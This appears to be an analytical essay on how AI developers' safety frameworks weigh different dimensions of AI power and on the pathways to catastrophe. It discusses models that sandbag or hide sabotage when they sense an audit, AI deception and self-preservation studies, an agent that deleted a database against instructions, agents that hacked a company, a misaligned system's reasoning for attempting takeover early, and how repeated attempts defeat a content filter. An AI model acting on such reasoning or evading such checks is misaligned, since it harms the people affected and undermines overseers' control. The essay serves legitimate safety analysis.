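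Task-based tests are also becoming less informative. According to the commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the company's best task-based tests for AI research have saturated, meaning that models now score too highly for the tests to distinguish a strong model from a stronger one. Anthropic (2026) had already written in February that ruling out an earlier version of the threshold required more subjective judgement than it would like.

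Anthropic assessed autonomy partly by testing what the model tends to do and partly by reasoning from how people use it. In the card, it raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low". It did so because it had become less certain, not because a test result was worse. Recently disclosed incidents in cybersecurity evaluations had shown model behavior that the tests had not revealed.

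In its *Risk Report* (August 2026), which covers all its models, Anthropic argues that the models are unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities and that it is very unlikely to have missed severe misalignment affecting everything they do. It bases this on experience with earlier models, the way it trained the new ones and an assessment of their behaviour. Its argument also relies on monitoring what the models do inside the company, running them in restricted environments and reviewing their code changes. It considers catastrophic harm from outside customers' use unlikely compared with harm from its own use.

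The conclusion depends more heavily on the claim about the models' propensities than on the safeguards. Anthropic considers it only "somewhat likely" that its safeguards would prevent a catastrophe if pervasive misalignment existed. Suppose, for illustration, that there is a 2% chance of such misalignment and a 60% chance that the safeguards would contain it. The remaining risk is 0.8%. If the chance of misalignment were 10%, the remaining risk would be 4% with the same safeguards.

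Propensities are hard to test because a model may notice the test. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) examines a measure that Anthropic published with Claude Mythos 5.2. In 43% of transcripts from automated audits, up from 35% for Mythos 5.1, evidence from inside the model suggested that it treated the situation as a test and that this affected a substantive choice. cheema objects that Anthropic gives little idea of how the behaviour changed. The kind of change matters more than the percentage, because an audit would fail in its purpose if the model hid sabotage when it suspected a test, whereas slightly greater politeness would be no great problem.

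Safeguards can also fail without any change in the model. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* describes how the company revised its view of the risk from known chemical and biological weapons after disclosing a gap in its classifiers, the programs that screen for dangerous requests. The gap had lasted eleven months, and tests of the model's knowledge could not have revealed it.

Safety assessments treat influence, money and physical action differently. The table of contents in Mowshowitz's *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026) shows that the November system card has a part on malicious influence campaigns, a form of misuse. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5, from June, reports results on Vending-Bench, the simulated vending machine business, in section 8, far from the weapons tests in section 2. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) lists "substantial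 progress on robotics evaluations" among the new model's achievements. So Anthropic has evidence about business skill and robotics, but presents it as a reason to use the model, not as part of the case that the model is safe.

Safety assessments test hacking heavily, but Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the August report leaves it out of its core threat models, even though the September card reports Anthropic's strongest hacking results yet.

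### Anthropic's threshold for faster AI progress

Anthropic's threshold for automated research is the clearest example of a safety test that cannot be settled by examining a single model. The threshold is crossed if models could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. It is also crossed if Anthropic "observes or expects" AI capabilities to improve twice as fast as they would without much help from AI, and at twice their fastest pace over at least three model generations without such help. For this second condition, automation must also plausibly account for much of the doubling, and further acceleration must seem likely.

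Doubling the rate of progress means making two years' progress in one. Anthropic gives the example of a company that normally triples both its computing power and the efficiency of its algorithms each year, a ninefold gain in total. At double the rate, it would make an 81-fold gain (9 × 9) in a year. This is different from making researchers twice as productive. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic's staff said in informal polls that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR estimated that the company's progress had sped up by a factor of about two.

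In August, Anthropic said publicly that AI was significantly speeding up its research, but not yet by a factor of 2. According to Brinsa, the private version of the report gave a central estimate just under 2, which Anthropic thought was more likely to be too high than too low, though it considered a true figure above 2 plausible. METR read the private version and calculated from its figures that one indicator implied a factor of 1.97. It suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

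That criticism is fair, because in Anthropic's own example a factor of 1.97 means a gain of about 76-fold a year instead of 81-fold, and nobody can measure progress precisely enough to tell the two apart. METR's later analysis of benchmark scores gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, depending on assumptions about task difficulty, and most of those assumptions fitted the data about equally well.

METR disagreed with Anthropic more about disclosure than about danger. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on July 15 was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold, which is meant as an early warning. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) adds that most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking they had not. By November,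 Cotra thought that the company had crossed it. She based this view, given in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026), on METR's public findings, and had not seen the redacted evidence or worked on the assessment.

Zinner compares Anthropic's filings for its planned sale of shares, in which the company changed its position over two weeks. On October 26, Anthropic warned that it might not notice a significant acceleration until afterwards. On November 2, it added that this had already happened. On November 9, it wrote in the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 that this model did not meet the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". The next day, it announced that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models.

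The two statements are compatible because one is about a model and the other is about a company. Acting on expectations also makes sense, because by the time benchmark scores show that progress has doubled, AI has already done the research behind it, and the company may be well into training the next model. But outsiders can check a forecast even less easily than a test result. METR includes forecasts for future models in the material it couldn't share because of Anthropic's redactions, and the filing doesn't identify the models or give the size of the acceleration that Anthropic expects.

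The consequences of crossing this threshold are also unclear. Once it is crossed, Anthropic plans to keep records of all critical AI development and have AI search them for suspicious behaviour by staff or models. It also plans ambitious security research and systematic checks of its models' behaviour. Its policy requires an external review when a risk report covers a "highly capable" model and leaves out important information. But Anthropic defines a highly capable model as one that crosses this threshold, and in this case the company's expected progress crossed it, rather than a particular model. Anthropic says it is still evaluating the implications.

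### Where coverage is thin

The table shows where each dimension appears in the three company frameworks and the EU Code. It lists delegated authority separately from persuasion because a system can have either without the other. A dash means there is no separate category.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind | EU Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cognitive capability | Weapons knowledge, AI research | Weapons knowledge, hacking, AI self-improvement | Weapons knowledge, hacking, AI research | Weapons knowledge, hacking |
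| Autonomy | Misaligned systems in high-stakes settings | Research categories; no thresholds yet | Misalignment | Loss of control |
| Persuasion | No threshold; some testing | Outside the framework | Harmful manipulation | Harmful manipulation |
| Delegated authority | Heavy reliance and access to sensitive assets | – | – | Level of human oversight |
| Economic leverage | No threshold; business tests count as performance | – | – | – |
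| Physical action | Robotics research in the threshold, but not evaluated | – | – | Control of physical systems, and access to them |

Safety assessments give cognitive capability by far the most attention and economic leverage the least. They cover physical action more than they appear to, because weapons tests concern physical harm that a model could cause through a person. However, these tests measure what the model knows, not whether it could get anyone to follow its instructions. Anthropic's threshold mentions robotics, but only in reference to AI that speeds up robotics research, so a model that was very good at operating robots would not cross it.

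Safety assessments give delegated authority some coverage, but not much. A system that ranks bids for a government could meet the heavy-reliance part of Anthropic's threshold, but the threshold also requires some capacity for subterfuge and a plausible path from sabotage to global catastrophe. A system that simply made bad decisions that nobody dared to overrule would probably fall outside it.

Anthropic's threshold for automated research covers energy, robotics and weapons development as well as AI, but the company evaluates only AI research for now. It says that AI research is probably the most suitable test for current systems and is easier to assess than the other fields, and that faster AI research could quickly lead to the other dangers. Anthropic also limits the policy to catastrophic risks and addresses other concerns through its rules for users and its research on AI's effects on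 society.

OpenAI tracks a danger only if it is plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either immediate or irreversible, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*. Slowly growing dependence on AI might fail this test because it is hard to measure, isn't sudden, and may become irreversible only after years.

Developers' explicit reasons for leaving money out of safety assessments are hard to find. The most likely reason is that a model's access to money depends on how it is deployed. A developer can test how well a model runs a simulated business, but it can't tell from the model how much money a future customer will make available or what authority an institution will delegate. This explanation works less well for a developer's own use of its models, since the developer decides what access and budgets they get.

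Researchers can measure a model's persuasive ability in experiments before release. But Goldman and Kahn (2025), in *OpenAI updated its safety framework*, report that OpenAI stopped treating mass manipulation as a critical risk in April 2025. The company now restricts the use of its tools for political campaigning and lobbying, sets rules for how its models should behave, and investigates influence operations. These measures can stop a customer who breaks the rules, but they don't set a level of persuasive ability at which OpenAI would hold back a model. Google DeepMind set such a level in September 2025.

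## Which dimensions matter most for which harm

Developers test cognitive capability much more than anything else, and whether they are right to do so depends on the harm they want to prevent. A model that can explain how to make a pathogen is dangerous even if it has no money. An agent that controls a dam's gates could flood a valley because it is bad at arithmetic. Sienicki and Sienicki argue for treating each route to harm separately, on the grounds that what matters depends on the threat pathway, the sequence of steps from a system's abilities and situation to a serious harm.

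That claim could be true merely by definition. If a pathway is defined as harm through delegated decisions, delegated authority must matter to it. A fairer test is whether changing one dimension reduces some risks while leaving others unchanged or making them worse.

### Decisive and major advantages

Bostrom called an AI's strategic advantage *decisive* if it would be enough for complete world domination. *Some conceptual highlights from “Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk”* (Sotala, 2018) adds a lower level, a *major* strategic advantage, which is enough to cause a catastrophe, defined as ten million or more deaths.

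Ruling the world and causing a catastrophe require different kinds of power. To rule the world, an AI system would have to defeat its opponents and then keep its power plants running, which for now takes tens of millions of people. A system could cause a catastrophe without surviving it, so it would need neither material self-sufficiency nor lasting support.

A decisive advantage is also hard to get. *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage*, by the blogger pimpale, defines it as the ability, and the plausible political will, to stop everyone else from developing stronger technology while continuing to develop your own. By this definition, a weapon that killed 99% of people might give a terrorist group a decisive advantage, but it wouldn't give one to a democracy, because a democracy would never use it. New weapons may also need scarce materials and slow experiments, victims may retaliate,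 and secrets leak. If several AI projects improve together over months or years, it's possible that none will get far enough ahead. The leading companies are close to each other today, so a major advantage seems likely to come well before a decisive one, if either comes at all.

Sotala points out that rivals could lead a misaligned system to act before it has a decisive advantage. Suppose a system has a 10% chance of success today and would have a 60% chance next year, but there is a 90% chance that a rival acts first. Waiting gives it a 6% chance (0.6 × 0.1), so a system that cared only about succeeding would act now. It would probably fail, but the attempt could still kill millions.

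Sotala also argues in *Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk* that a system doesn't need to be superintelligent to be this dangerous. A few *crucial capabilities*, such as social manipulation, cyberwarfare or biological warfare, could be enough, and according to Sotala they could emerge anywhere between narrow AI and superintelligence. A system that is bad at most components of intelligence could still be excellent at the one that matters, which answers people who dismiss the danger because intelligence has many components.

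An AI system can cause harm without excellent skills if defences are weak, and a position of authority can replace skill altogether. A person of ordinary intelligence with authority over a nuclear arsenal could start a world war, and so could an AI system with the same authority.

### The five pathways compared

The entries in the matrix below are judgements. A dimension is "necessary" if the pathway would probably fail without it, "substitutable" if another kind of power could do the same job, and "minor" if it makes little difference.

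| Pathway | Cognitive capability | Physical action | Economic leverage | Political and social influence | Autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Takeover by a misaligned system | Necessary, but a few skills may suffice | Substitutable at first; needed later to manage without people | Substitutable | Substitutable | Necessary, especially resistance to correction |
| Catastrophic misuse | Necessary, in whatever the user lacks | Substitutable: the user can supply it | Minor | Minor, unless manipulation is the weapon | Minor for advice, important for large-scale hacking |
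| Seizure of power by a small group | Necessary, at about the level of the people it replaces | Substitutable with delegated authority | Minor | Substitutable with armed force | Necessary, but only from people outside the group |
| Gradual loss of human influence | Necessary, at a moderate level in many systems | Needed if AI is to replace most workers and soldiers | Substitutable with delegated authority | Substitutable with economic leverage | Permission to act matters; resistance does not |
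| Accidents in critical services | More of it usually helps | Substitutable: control of machines, money or decisions is enough | Substitutable, as before | Substitutable, as before | Necessary: the system acts before anyone checks |

**Takeover.** A system can't pursue a goal of its own if it waits for instructions, and it won't achieve much if people can easily correct it. Money, followers and machines are more interchangeable. A system that needs servers might rent them, hack into them or persuade an administrator to provide them. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* reflects this by listing "earning or seizing" money and computing resources as one ability that could undermine human control, along with persuasion, cyberattacks and evading oversight. It judges that current systems are not yet capable enough to cause a loss of control.

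The evidence on this pathway is thin. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 19 studies of eight properties, including strategic deception and self-preservation. It rated loss of control "weakly plausible", which is a grade of the evidence, not a probability. Deception had the broadest support. The two studies of autonomous replication had conflicting results, and no study gave strong grounds for expecting its results to hold outside the test. The review covered models from mid-2025 or earlier, and that last objection has since become weaker, because the agents that broke into Hugging Face a year later attacked a real company.

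For **misuse**, the dimension that matters most is the one the user lacks. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) describes misuse for weapons as a person deliberately using a competent model. That person already has a motive and the ability to act physically, and perhaps some money. A malicious undergraduate may lack only expertise, while a state weapons laboratory may lack very little. Physical obstacles help more against some weapons than others. pimpale notes that a biological weapon needs a laboratory but a cyberweapon needs only a computer.

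**Gradual loss of influence.** People could lose influence gradually without any single system being very powerful, so the scores for individual systems could all look harmless while this happened. Sienicki and Sienicki stress that delegation alone is not permanent disempowerment, because people may still be able to change the rules or replace the system. Disempowerment becomes permanent only if they lose every realistic way of doing so. Uuk and colleagues left this pathway out of their review, so their judgment of "weakly plausible" doesn't cover it.

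**Accidents** are the only pathway that weak reasoning makes worse. Stix and colleagues describe an AI system that deleted an entire database despite an instruction not to change the code. OpenAI's agent Operator also made a purchase without asking, when the user had requested only the cheapest option. Stix and colleagues don't count either case as loss of control, for which they set a rough lower limit of about $1.4 billion in economic damage, adapted from a US government threshold for national emergencies.

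Small errors can grow when systems depend closely on each other. Chin draws on the theory of "normal accidents", which holds that parts can each work as intended and still combine to cause a disaster. Suppose hospitals' ordering agents detect that a drug is running low and double their orders to be safe. The supplier's agent detects the surge in demand and starts rationing, so the hospitals' agents order even more. Each agent has followed a sensible rule, but a shortage that would have lasted a week lasts months. Smarter agents might predict this, but testing each one separately would not reveal the problem.

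So the claim passes its test. Taking away a model's tools would prevent most accidents and make takeover much harder, but a would-be poisoner could still read the model's answers. Removing its knowledge of viruses would hinder the poisoner but do nothing about the dam. Cognitive capability is the exception because it is necessary on four of the five pathways. That is a fair reason for developers to test it most, but not to neglect the other dimensions.

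### Seizure of power by people using AI

AI makes a seizure of power easier if it can replace the soldiers and officials who might refuse to help. The dimension that matters therefore depends on whom the plotters need to replace. They could replace soldiers with armed drones and officials with AI systems that have delegated authority.

*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) describes two other routes. A state might turn a modest military lead into a decisive one, for example in cyberspace. People with secret access to an advanced system could use it to persuade key decision-makers.

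An AI system doesn't have to be misaligned to help carry out a coup. Plotters would want one that obeys them completely, so training a model to follow its operator's every instruction could make a takeover by the model less likely but a coup more likely. A coup also requires a different kind of autonomy, in which the system is independent of courts, regulators and the rest of the government but not of the plotters.

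The plotters would also be taking a risk. Rulers have always needed armies and feared them. *Compute-Sovereignty Capture* (2026) argues that AI changes this problem because it makes the state more capable but its leader dependent on AI agents and the companies that provide them. A comment in the online discussion of *AI-enabled coups* adds that people who use AI to seize power have to trust it and can't easily use other people to keep it in check, so they would also make it very easy for a misaligned system to take power for itself. If that is right, training AI to obey protects against takeover only as long as the AI is really obedient.

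One traditional defence against coups is to divide armed force between rival organisations, such as an army and a national guard. *Compute-Sovereignty Capture* says that the digital version works only if no single coalition can block every way of recovering control. Suppose a government could regain control of its drones through company A's software, through company B's backup system, or by sending technicians to disable them by hand. If B's backup runs in A's data centre and the technicians need access codes from A, then A can block all three by itself. If the government moved the backup elsewhere and gave the technicians their own codes, A would need the help of both B and the technicians to block them all.

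### Three rival priorities

An assessor with limited time still has to start somewhere, and researchers disagree about where.

The best reason to put cognition first is that it may lead to the other dimensions of power, because AI can help build better AI. Chan and colleagues report that the share of Anthropic's research and development work that AI completed with only high-level supervision rose from 1% to 26% between March and August 2026.

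This feedback loop speeds up if *r*, the returns to research effort, is above 1, because better AI then adds research effort faster than new ideas become harder to find. In the simplest model, where extra researchers never get in each other's way, each doubling of AI's efficiency takes 2^(1/r − 1) times as long as the one before. Each doubling therefore takes about 21% less time than the last if r = 1.5, and twice as long if r = 0.5. Chan and colleagues cite central estimates of 1.2 to 1.9 from three areas of AI research. If r stayed at those levels after full automation and nothing else slowed progress, progress would become ten times as fast within about a year and a half.

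Computing power may well be another obstacle. If the amount that experiments need grows in proportion to the size of the largest models, the limited data suggest that better software alone could not cause such an explosion. Chan and colleagues also accept that AI might become superhuman in mathematics and hacking long before it becomes superhuman in general.

Cognition also has the practical advantage that developers can test it before release. But Stix and colleagues doubt that the results are easy to act on. Researchers haven't agreed on which capabilities could cause a loss of control, what those capabilities consist of, or how much of each is too much. They know even less about how to set a threshold for combinations of capabilities.

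Stix and colleagues would therefore start with what people can limit directly: where a system works, what it can reach and what it has permission to do. People can see without a theory of intelligence that an AI system that transcribes old documents for an army poses a very different risk from one that selects the army's targets. These limits also work whatever the cause of a failure. If a system can't transfer money, then misalignment, a bug or a forged email can't make it do so. Stix and colleagues think malfunctions would sometimes occur even if the alignment problem were solved.

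However, this approach does little to prevent dangerous advice, and a capable system might gain access by hacking or by persuading a user to grant it. The limits also may not last, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that organisations may face pressure to spend less on safeguards such as restricted permissions when these are costly or slow to develop.

The case for putting economic and political influence first is that they build up unnoticed and are hard to reverse. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts about 24 risks in three rounds. The experts saw each other's reasoning between rounds. The table shows their average estimates of the chance of catastrophe by 2030.

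| Risk | Business as usual | With pragmatic safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous AI capabilities | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 12% |
| Concentration of power | 18.0% | 11% |
| Competition between developers or states | 16.6% | 7% |

One expert called concentration of power "perhaps the most stubbornly persistent risk", because the organisations that develop AI are also well placed to benefit from it. The averages hardly support this, since safeguards reduce the estimate for concentration of power by 39% and the estimate for weapons and cyberattacks by 43%, a small difference that could easily be noise. The survey also covered power that people and companies gain through AI, not power held by AI systems. Its definition of catastrophe includes financial losses of $100 billion, so its estimates are not specific to Sotala's ten million deaths.

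The argument from irreversibility doesn't depend on the survey, though, since a ministry may be unable to replace a system once the people who used to do the work have left. The main counterargument is that slow harms leave time to correct them, but that is true only if somebody is watching, and most delegation looks like ordinary efficiency at the time.

Much of this disagreement comes from imagining a single assessor. A developer can test a model for weapons knowledge, but it can't know how much a future customer will rely on the model. A hospital can restrict an agent's permissions but can't test it for weapons knowledge. Only a regulator is likely to notice that half the hospitals in a country depend on the same system. Just before release, cognition should come first, because a developer can't recall what users have already learned. After release, permissions are the best place to start,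 because they are easy to change and the changes take effect quickly. Influence is rarely the most urgent problem, but somebody has to measure it early to give later measurements a baseline.

### Three power profiles

An assessor who followed the pathways to harm would treat the three imaginary systems below very differently. A single averaged score might rank them close together, because each has one obvious strength.

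| | Reasoner without tools | Payment agent | Trusted adviser |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Situation** | Expert in biology and mathematics; answers the public in a chat window | Modest model that pays a hospital group's bills, up to $20 million a day | Average model that recommends which bridges a ministry should repair |
| **Main strength** | Cognitive capability | Economic leverage, with high autonomy | Political influence |
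| **Main pathway** | Misuse | Accidents | Gradual loss of influence |
| **Verdict** | Not ready for public release without strong safeguards | Acceptable with narrower permissions | Acceptable if the ministry can still manage without it |
| **Best remedy** | Block dangerous requests and vet expert users | Check payments to new accounts | Have officials decide some cases without it |
| **Poor remedy** | A spending cap | A filter for weapons questions | An off switch |

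The reasoner can't do much by itself, but people can use it to do harm. Suppose a filter catches 99% of dangerous requests. Someone who made 100 independent attempts would have about a 63% chance of getting at least one through (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰). If the developer closed the account after three blocked requests, the chance would fall to about 3%, although the person might open another account. The developer also has to stop anyone from stealing the model, since a thief could run it without the filter.

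The payment agent makes about 2,000 payments a day, averaging $10,000 each. If one in 1,000 goes to the wrong place, the hospitals misdirect about $20,000 a day and probably get much of it back. A single mistake that affects every payment is more dangerous. The agent might act on a forged notice that all the suppliers have changed banks, and send a whole day's $20 million to a thief. If it could send no more than $200,000 a day to new accounts without a person's approval, the same mistake would lose at most $200,000 a day. A better model might spot the forgery, but the limit would cap the loss even if the model missed it.

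Even the full $20 million is far below the $1.4 billion that Stix and colleagues use. But if 100 hospital groups used the same agent and the same forgery fooled all of them, the loss would be $2 billion. Each group would miss this total in its own assessment because it would count only its own $20 million.

Officials accept 97% of the adviser's recommendations, but that rate alone doesn't show how much the adviser influences them. Its power in Dahl's sense is 0.07 if officials would have chosen the same bridges 90% of the time without advice, and 0.57 if they would have done so 40% of the time. The ministry could find out by having officials decide a random sample of cases before they see the recommendation, which would also keep them in practice. An off switch is a poor remedy because officials who have lost the skill to judge bridges may not know when to use it.

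Now suppose the hospital group replaces its modest payment model with the strong reasoner. The new agent makes fewer mistakes and is harder to fool, so accidents become less likely. But one system now has expert skills, $20 million a day and permission to act alone, which brings it closer to the combination a takeover requires than either original system was. Because the upgrade has reduced one risk and increased another, the assessor can't reuse the two earlier verdicts. The limit on new accounts is still useful, but the hospital group now also needs to know whether the agent would try to get round it.
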